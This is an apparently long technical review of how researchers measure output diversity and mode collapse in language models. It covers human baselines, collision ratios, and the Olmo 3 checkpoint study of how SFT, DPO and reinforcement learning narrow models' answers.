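Even when two answers express different ideas, their cosine is more likely than not to exceed 0.7. Much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same prompt, but some remains. In the original paper, 61.2% of pairs exceed 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs labelled as different ideas.

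The clusters come from the same embeddings used to compute the cosines, so the procedure selects pairs that the encoder already places apart, which could make the baseline too low. Clustering can also split one idea into several groups, which would make the baseline too high. Where HDBSCAN failed, the team had to fix the number of clusters, but changing that number from three to eight moved the median only from 0.715 to 0.728.

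The labels avoid the circularity, but they cover only 15 prompts and depend on how finely one model divides ideas. That model wrote none of the answers. The two methods are very different, and their medians were within 0.02 of each other, which is reassuring.

In both, models wrote all the answers, so any habits of phrasing that models share but people don't are part of the baseline, and the comparison can't detect them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a model's style alone raises similarity. Pairs of answers to different prompts had a median cosine similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when two models did, so style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. It might still raise similarity when the topic is the same.

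The ratios of 1.9 and 3.1 also compare unlike quantities. The baseline pools 43 models, so nearly all its pairs join answers from two different models, while the 61.2% describes repeated answers from a single model. The units may differ too. The original paper's text describes the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the chart it summarises appears to sort whole sets by their average similarity, like the chart behind the 79%. If so, the matching baseline is the share of prompts whose different-idea pairs average above 0.8, which was 22% with clustering and one prompt in 15 with labels. The excess would then be larger than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated.

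This mismatch affects the between-model results less, because both they and the baseline mostly compare answers from different models. The between-model averages range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as the similarity between answers with different ideas. The cosine therefore gives reason to think that the most similar pairs of models share ideas more than the prompt requires, but little reason to think so for the least similar pairs.

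Another of the original paper's statistics had no baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each query from 25 models, found the 50 most similar, and counted the models that wrote them. The average was about eight. If every model answered in its own distinct way, the count would be one. At the other extreme, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if the 50 answers were a random draw, each model would have a 12.5% chance of being absent, so about 21.9 of the 25 would appear. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured the count that 25 varied writers would produce.

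Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. In the caption of their main chart, they now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". They also softened their conclusion, which in an earlier version called for solutions at the level of model training, and now present training as one part of a broader approach that includes sampling methods. They don't cite the critique, so these edits are the closest they come to a reply. The measured similarities are unchanged.

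### From a raw share to an excess

Suppose a share *s* of a model's pairs exceeds a threshold, and a share *b* of the baseline pairs does. The simplest comparison is the difference, *s* − *b*. Dividing by the largest difference possible gives a corrected excess:

corrected excess = (s − b) / (1 − b)

This value is 0 when the model's pairs pass the threshold as often as the baseline pairs do, and 1 when all the model's pairs pass. The table gives this value for the min-p figures, treating them as shares of pairs, as the original text does.

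| Threshold and baseline | Model | Baseline | Difference | Ratio | Corrected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, different prompts | 61.2% | 0.05% | 61 points | about 1,200 | 61% |
| 0.8, different clusters | 61.2% | 32% | 29 points | 1.9 | 43% |
| 0.8, different labelled ideas | 61.2% | 20% | 41 points | 3.1 | 52% |
| 0.7, different clusters | 81% | 61% | 20 points | 1.3 | 51% |
| 0.7, different labelled ideas | 81% | 54% | 27 points | 1.5 | 59% |

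The ratio falls sharply when the threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.7, although the corrected excess rises. Ratios are therefore a poor choice for the main figure to report, especially when the baseline is low, because a tiny change in *b* can then multiply them.

With the different-idea baseline, the corrected excess can be used to estimate how many pairs of the model's answers share an idea. If pairs with different ideas pass the threshold at the baseline rate, the extra passes must come from pairs that share one. Even if every same-idea pair passed, 52% of the pairs would have to share an idea to produce the labelled result at 0.8. If only 85% of them passed, the required share would be (0.612 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20), or 63%. These estimates are reliable only if the baseline, which comes mostly from pairs of answers by different models, also fits pairs of answers by one model.

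Similarity above this baseline isn't necessarily a fault, because the baseline is built to contain no shared ideas, and any group of people would repeat some. The baseline removes the similarity that comes from the prompt, but it doesn't measure how much repetition to expect.

A single baseline for all prompts can also mislead. The typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 clustered prompts. On a prompt near the top of that range, most pairs would pass 0.8 even if every answer had a different idea. On a prompt near the bottom, a model could repeat an idea often without many pairs passing 0.8. It is better to compute the excess for each prompt against its own baseline, average the results and bootstrap over prompts. Reporting more than one threshold shows whether the result depends on the cut-off.

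One could also set the threshold from human judgement, by finding the cosine similarity above which people usually say that two answers share an idea. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares similarity measures with people's ratings of 90 pairs of answers for similarity overall, in meaning and in form. Ninety pairs is a reasonable number for checking whether a measure follows human opinion, but far too few for setting a threshold for each prompt.

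### Human answers to the same prompt

Concern about homogenization is usually that text will become less varied if chatbots replace a variety of human writers. Testing this requires a comparison with human writing, which neither of the baselines above provides. A model that constantly uses a river as a metaphor for time might have collapsed, or it might be reproducing what people write, since people have used that metaphor since at least Heraclitus. Identical answers are ambiguous for the same reason, because many people asked to complete "as busy as a" would also choose the same word.

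*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* provides the missing comparison with human answers for 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts come from OpenAssistant2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and each has at least three human answers. Twenty-three open-weight models answered every prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
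| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Resampling one model instead of asking several people raises the average by 0.200. Of that, 0.107 is the difference between resampling one model and asking several models, and the remaining 0.093 is the difference between asking several models and asking several people.

Which gap matters depends on the claim. The larger gap is relevant to what would happen if everyone consulted the same chatbot instead of different people. But it compares one source with many, and a person can't be resampled as a model can, because they will remember their earlier answer. The smaller gap compares different models with different people, so it is the fairer test of whether models as a group are less varied. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, partly because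 some small models wrote incoherent text in it.

The average cosine can be used to compare 50 model answers with about three human ones, but a Vendi score or a count of ideas would need three answers from each side. With so few human answers to each prompt, the baseline is reliable only as an average over many prompts.

Length is harder to control for. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. Cutting every answer to its first 500 characters reduced the gap between same-model and human similarity only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.134 with the encoder BGE-M3. But the cut shortened 80% of the model answers and 38% of the human ones, so the comparison was mostly between the openings of model answers and complete human answers. A better test would ask the models for answers of human length. In 63% of the model-prompt combinations, none of the 50 samples was that short.

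According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses on standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the responses.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource a human baseline in a pilot on three prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. They recommend using attention checks and verifying where each answer came from.

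Machine-written answers in the human baseline normally make models look less collapsed. Suppose half of the baseline answers came from various chatbots. A quarter of the pairs would then join two machine answers, with an average cosine of 0.750. Half would join a machine answer to a human one, with an average of 0.70, and a quarter would join two human answers, with an average of 0.657. (The 0.70 is an assumption; the other two values come from the multilingual study.) The "human" average would be 0.702, and the measured gap between models and people would shrink from 0.093 to 0.048. Answers written before chatbots became common avoid this problem, but models may have seen them in training, and their topics may be out of date.

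### A target distribution

A human baseline often stands in for the distribution a model should reproduce. For some tasks, that target is explicit. A model that simulates survey respondents should give each answer about as often as the population does, so too much variety is an error, as is too little.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If the shares of the possible answers are p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

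collision probability = Σ pᵢ²

The effective number with q = 2 is one divided by the collision probability. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. R above 1 means collapse, and R below 1 means over-dispersion, where the model is more varied than the target. The table shows a made-up survey question with three options.

| | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Collision probability | R |
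|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | |
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.665 | 1.75 |
| Model B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.88 |
| Model C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Model A has collapsed relative to the population, and model B is too varied. Model C is exactly as diverse as the population, but its answer shares are wrong, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model matches its target. The answer shares have to be compared separately.

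Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. They gave each model a demographic profile and a question, then recorded its probabilities for the answer options. For comparison, they measured how often two different respondents in the same group agreed, using only groups with at least 60 respondents. Three of the models had median ratios of model to human agreement between 1.61 and 2.92, so their effective number of answers was about one third to two thirds of the human figure. The fourth model's ratio started closest to 1.

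The team then fine-tuned the models on survey responses. A little training could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the model that had started closest to 1 reached 2.22 before falling back toward 1. After roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) uses a similar baseline for ratings of emotions on a six-point scale. For the United States, the average effective number of categories in the models' ratings was 2.79, compared with 4.94 for people. The figures were 3.3 and 5.26 for Mexico, and 3.23 and 5.26 for Chile. Ratings don't need an encoder, which removes one source of doubt about the comparison.

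### Similarity in place of exact matches

Because long answers almost never match exactly, Skobelev and colleagues also define a version that uses the average similarity between two answers instead of the chance that they match. The similarity can be any function that ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for identical answers, such as a rescaled cosine.

They also used it to compare programs written by the same four models with accepted human solutions to coding problems. They based similarity on the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree, a diagram of its structure, into another's. Before fine-tuning, median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than the human solutions, and those from both Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

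This is good evidence that models aren't always too repetitive, but some of the extra variety behind the low ratios may come from incorrect programs. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, and wrong programs can differ from one another in many ways. One base model also had usable results on only 986 of the 2,647 problems.

Part of the paper's theory explains why a model can miss in either direction. Let *b* be the difference between the model's answer shares and the target's. For a single fixed model:

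model's collision probability = target's + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ + Σ bᵢ²

The last term is never negative, so it can only push towards collapse. The middle term is negative when the model takes probability away from the target's common answers. For model B in the table, the middle term is −0.093 and the last term is 0.047, which together lower the collision probability from 0.38 to 0.333. In an average over repeated training runs, random differences between the runs add another term that pushes towards collapse.

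Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities, or the two average similarities, can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the model. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the target's answers than the target distribution itself would. A divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1, so a model that predicts survey answers very well must have nearly the right diversity. The guarantee is much weaker for long texts because divergence accumulates over tokens. At an average of 0.01 per token, 200 tokens give a divergence of 2 and a limit of about 1.4, which is uninformative because two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

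The ratio also depends on how the cosines are scaled. The multilingual study's average cosines of 0.857 for one model and 0.657 for different people give a ratio of 1.30. Mapping cosines from the range −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1 changes the averages to 0.929 and 0.829, and the ratio to 1.12. The model is more repetitive on both scales, but the size of the ratio is comparable between models only if the encoder and scale are fixed. Mean pairwise distance is clearer here. The model's answers are 0.143 apart on average and the people's are 0.343 apart, so the model has about 42% of the human spread.

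The evaluator has to choose a target for diversity and defend that choice. For simulated survey respondents, the target is the diversity of the surveyed population, preferably weighted to match the country. A brainstorming tool may need to produce more varied answers than people ordinarily give, since people use it to find ideas they would not have had. Medical advice may need to vary less than what people say about medicine, because some of that variety is mistakes.

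## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 Reddit posts, from a model after SFT and again after RLHF. They measured lexical, semantic and logical diversity separately, and later studies have kept much of this design. RLHF sharply reduced lexical and semantic diversity among summaries of the same post, and slightly reduced it among summaries of different posts. Logical diversity hardly changed. When they instead used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, lexical and semantic diversity across posts did not fall, so the reward model alone cannot explain the drop across posts after RLHF.

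Their diversity comparison began with the SFT model, so it could not show whether SFT had already reduced diversity. The slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* nevertheless cite it for the claim that SFT models don't lose diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SFT and reward-based tuning have different effects on the diversity of next-token predictions and of finished outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found the steepest loss at DPO for stories and at SFT for reasoning. Determining which stage reduces diversity requires a checkpoint from every stage, all descended from one base model.

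### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 family provides those checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million answers with reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards follow.
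- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models. The later stages use the same methods as Think's.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards for different versions.

The 15 tasks cover summaries, maths, code, instructions, stories and contested values, usually with 500 prompts per task. For each prompt, the team sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 and removed any reasoning traces. They computed mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score from all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings, and measured logical diversity with a classifier and lexical diversity with a length-adjusted version of distinct-n.

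The table gives the mean pairwise distance averaged over the 15 tasks. The brackets show the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over tasks.

| Line | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.323 | 0.120 (−62) | 0.104 (−4) | 0.117 (+4) |
| Instruct | 0.323 | 0.190 (−38) | 0.119 (−23) | 0.107 (−5) |

The Think and Instruct lines both ended with a little over a third of the base model's semantic diversity, but they lost it at different stages. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Lexical diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.58 in both final models, although it fell on school maths and code-writing problems. Logical diversity fell modestly, from 1.03 to 0.93 for Think and 0.86 for Instruct. On this scale, 0 means the answers imply one another and 1 means they are logically unrelated.

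The loss of diversity varied by task. Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only 20% on short news summaries from the XSum dataset. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average, but most of them also changed much less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

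Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before each answer made Think's answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. The paper reports no recovery of diversity on any task, but its table shows a large recovery on summaries. For the final Think model, mean pairwise distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on one of the two news datasets. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added spread may come from poor or off-topic text. On the other twelve tasks, the distance averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning. These results support the conclusion that training had narrowed the answers themselves on those tasks.

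### Why the same method removed different amounts

SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its training answers. If 90% of those answers use one approach, a model that fits them perfectly will use it 90% of the time, however varied its answers were before. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large loss at SFT to its two teachers, which probably produced similar answers. Instruct's broader data preserved more variety, which left more for DPO to remove.

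However, the two lines are not parallel experiments, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. The mean distance fell from 0.323 in the base model to 0.120 after Think's SFT, then rose to 0.190 after Instruct's SFT. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, and the second round raised diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. This supports the claim that the data matter, since the same method lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. But the second dataset also dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions. Nobody trained the base model on the Instruct data alone, so the study cannot isolate the effect of having more sources.

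Springer and colleagues varied the number of topics in the training data while keeping its size fixed. They trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics also wrote stories about fewer topics. This is direct evidence that narrow SFT data cause narrow outputs, at least for small models and simple stories.

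DPO has a different objective. It rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If there are two possible answers and one has a reward 2β higher than the other, the odds of the higher-reward answer grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

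| Shares before | Favoured answer | Shares after | Effective number before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | A | A 88%, B 12% | 2.00, 1.44 |
| A 90%, B 10% | A | A 98.5%, B 1.5% | 1.38, 1.08 |
| A 90%, B 10% | B | A 55%, B 45% | 1.38, 1.99 |

The same preference reduces diversity more in a model that starts with more of it, as the explanation by Karouzos and colleagues predicts. The last row shows that preference tuning can also raise diversity when it favours an answer the model rarely gave. This could be why DPO raised Instruct's mean distance on school maths from 0.105 to 0.141, though the study did not test this explanation.

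DPO removed 37% of the diversity that Instruct had after SFT but only 14% of Think's. Think's lower diversity after SFT does not fully explain this difference, because the ideal solution predicts a larger proportional loss for a model that has already collapsed. In the example, if A and B are at distance 1, the expected distance between two answers falls by 58% from the even start and by 84% from the uneven one. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's updates become small when the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what the model already writes. Another possible explanation is that the preference data differed, since Instruct's pairs included multi-turn conversations and comparisons judged by GPT models. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

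An earlier paper by the same team, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), includes cases where preference tuning did not reduce diversity. The team adapted Llama 3.1 8B from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, then measured diversity on news. The table shows semantic diversity for four of the methods tested, including the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO.

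| SFT data | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News with machine-written summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The same methods lowered diversity, left it almost unchanged or raised it, depending on the SFT data. The middle row is weak evidence that preference tuning preserves diversity. The lexical and logical scores hardly changed either, so the tuning may have had little effect on the model's news summaries. The last row is more informative, because PPO and GRPO more than tripled a very low score. Skobelev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SFT, which in their tests could raise or lower a model's diversity towards a target.

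### Lost errors and real narrowing

A fall in diversity can mean that a model has stopped making varied mistakes, that its good answers have become more alike, or both. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed the mean pairwise distance over all the answers, then over the correct ones only. Dividing the fall in the correct-only distance by the fall in the distance over all answers gives the share of the lost diversity that comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

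Suppose a base model gives ten answers, five of them correct. The mean distance is 0.10 between correct answers and 0.28 for all other pairs. Ten of the 45 pairs contain two correct answers, so the overall mean is (10 × 0.10 + 35 × 0.28)/45 = 0.24.

| Model | All answers | Correct answers only | Real narrowing as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, five of ten correct | 0.24 | 0.10 | |
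| Tuned model A, all correct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Tuned model B, all correct | 0.03 | 0.03 | 33% |

Model A lost more than half of the base model's diversity, but all of the loss came from removing errors. Model B lost 0.21, of which 0.14 came from removing errors and 0.07 from correct answers becoming less varied.

The next table applies this calculation to the base model and the final Instruct model, using the distances in the paper's appendix.

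| Task | All answers, base and tuned | Correct only, base and tuned | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172, 0.078 | 0.135, 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146, 0.057 | 0.119, 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198, 0.101 | 0.145, 0.087 | 60% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349, 0.154 | 0.333, 0.155 | 91% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.411, 0.093 | 0.123, 0.091 | 10% |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.291, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.058 | 62% |

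The paper's text gives somewhat different shares: 57% to 64% for the maths tasks, 83% for IFEval and less than 10% for HumanEval. The largest discrepancy is on MBPP, where the text attributes 38% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers, but the appendix gives 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so the two components may be swapped in the text. Based on the appendix figures, narrowing among correct answers accounts for most of the loss on five of the six tasks.

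HumanEval is the exception, but its figures are doubtful because one of the paper's tables gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% and another gives 18%. The correct-only distance is also subject to selection bias, because it needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and a weak model gets those mainly on easy problems, which may have only one obvious solution. If so, the base model's correct answers would look more alike than they would on the full set of problems, and the calculation would understate the narrowing. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts on which both models gave at least two correct answers.

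The opposite error can also occur, when the overall diversity score is stable but the correct answers are very similar to each other. One RL-Zero model trained on code solved 67% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt. Its answers were 0.439 apart on average, slightly more than the base model's, but its correct programs were only 0.071 apart.

### More good answers, but more alike

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how much usable variety a model produces, which they call effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, this is the number of distinct, valid outputs divided by the number of samples.

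Suppose a base model writes 32 programs. Four run, and each does something different, so the model scores 4/32, or 0.125. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 run, but those 28 do only 14 different things, so it scores 14/32, or 0.44. The tuned model repeats itself more among valid programs, but it gives someone who wants distinct working programs 14 of them instead of four.

The researchers tested this on base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using 108 programming tasks that specify the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. Two programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on every test input, so the comparison needs neither an encoder nor a judge. Preference-tuned models had lower embedding diversity but higher effective semantic diversity than SFT and base models. Among only the valid programs, preference-tuned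 models had more duplicates than SFT models, which agrees with the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3.

As printed, the pairwise formula that Shypula and colleagues adopted for programs assigns a distance of 1 to any pair in which only one program is valid. A model that writes the same valid program 16 times and 16 invalid ones would score 0.52, while a model that writes that valid program all 32 times would score 0. A rise from low to moderate validity can therefore raise the score without adding a distinct valid program. The simple count does not have this flaw, nor does their measure for stories, which multiplies the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality of each. On 100 creative writing prompts, preference-tuned models also scored higher on the story measure than SFT models, and SFT models scored higher than base models. However, both the quality and the similarity ratings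 came from a language model.

### Is the loss harmful?

Karouzos and colleagues found that a model with less varied output can gain less from repeated sampling. On school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, while Think's rose from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model each solved about 49% in one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as far apart as Think's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. This suggests that varied attempts help, although voting also depends on whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

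Voting lowered the accuracy of both the base model and the final Think model on a test of common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception. A drop in diversity also does not always mean that users lose options. Suppose a base model recommends therapy, exercise or medication in separate answers, and a tuned model discusses all three every time. The distance between the tuned model's answers may be close to zero, yet each user sees more options than before. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites studies in which current models tend to combine perspectives in this way, with less variety between answers. Pairwise distances may also be close to zero for a model that gives everyone the same single recommendation, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

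Dhingra argues that the value of variation depends on the purpose of the task. Answers should be consistent on facts and safety rules but varied in creative work and in representing different groups. A single request can involve several purposes. Someone who asks about severe chronic pain needs consistent information about dangerous doses but a range of treatments, and a single diversity score for the whole answer would combine variation in both.

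This framework fits the Olmo 3 results better than calling collapse harmful or harmless in general. Removing wrong answers to maths problems is a benefit. The losses on contested values deserve more concern, because Think and Instruct each kept only 22% of the base model's diversity on those prompts, and no correct answer could justify the convergence. However, the scores do not show which viewpoints disappeared.

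### Larger models

The Olmo 3 comparison covers only one model size, so it cannot show whether the loss of diversity grows with scale. Springer and colleagues compared public base models with their official tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. They measured diversity with labels rather than embeddings. A language model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and genre, and the diversity score was the average entropy of the labels. The gap between base and tuned models widened with size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones.

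Their explanation is that larger models fit the SFT data more closely and so reproduce more of its narrowness. In their own training runs, models that predicted held-out SFT data better were less diverse, and adding SFT examples reduced diversity further. The trend with size was less clear in those runs, which covered a smaller range of model sizes.

| Parameters | Base model | After ordinary SFT | Gap | After SFT with preserved annotations |
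|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 8.30 |

The gap was largest for the middle size, and the tuned models did not become steadily less diverse with size. So the evidence that collapse worsens with scale comes mainly from the public models, whose developers may have used different tuning data for different sizes.

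The last column shows Springer and colleagues' proposed method. During pretraining, the model learns to write short tags, such as a topic and a place, before each passage. SFT then trains it to write a good response given the tags but barely changes how it chooses them. At 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap. Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT on average, so a model can learn to follow instructions without most of the collapse.

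Shypula and colleagues appear to disagree about size mostly because their measure, effective semantic diversity, includes quality. Their larger models scored higher because they produced more good outputs. When the judge ignored quality, larger models' creative writing was slightly less diverse than smaller models'. The studies may still differ on base models. Without the quality adjustment, the larger base models that Shypula and colleagues tested looked less diverse in creative writing, but with so few pairs of models the result could be chance (p = 0.062).

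### Which Olmo 3 results survive the known pitfalls

The large overall loss of diversity is a reliable finding. Using the same temperature for every model made the loss look smaller. At its recommended settings, the base model's mean distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323, although that check changed both temperature and top-p, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Sixteen answers per prompt are enough to estimate mean pairwise distance when the average covers hundreds of prompts, but too few to interpret Vendi scores of 3.4 and 1.8 as counts of modes.

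Relying on one general encoder is a weakness, but a threefold fall in diversity is too large to attribute to the encoder without evidence. Answer length is also an unlikely explanation, because all-mpnet-base-v2 was only weakly sensitive to length in the Reddit test. Truncation is a bigger concern because the average answer exceeded the encoder's usual input limit on seven of the 15 tasks, including some that were not stories. But diversity fell just as sharply on news summaries, whose average lengths of 120 to 158 words were within that limit.

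It is less certain how much diversity is lost at each stage. The Olmo 3 checkpoints responded differently to temperature in D K and Hatzel's test, so at temperature 1.0 the models might keep more diversity after SFT and lose more at DPO than they did at 0.6. The chat template could matter too, since the Olmo 3 study never tested a tuned model without it. The study also has only one training run per stage. The small gain from reinforcement learning in Think appeared on 13 of the 15 tasks, so it is probably not sampling noise, but another run might not reproduce it.

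The small difference between the final models' average distances, 0.117 and 0.107, is not reliable because the order can change with the measure. On HumanEval, Think's answers were further apart than Instruct's under the general encoder (0.117 against 0.093), but less varied when correct answers were compared by program structure (0.53 against 0.59). The program-structure measure, which was designed for code, better fits the results of repeated attempts. Instruct's success rate rose from 81% with one attempt to 98% with sixteen, while Think's rose from 88% to 96%. Some HumanEval text also appeared in the training data, with an overlap of 30% for Instruct's SFT set, and memorised solutions could make a model's answers look more alike.

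Evaluators could test the division between stages without training new models, because the checkpoints are public. They would need to sample each checkpoint at several temperatures, with and without the chat template, and score the answers with a second encoder that takes their full text as input.
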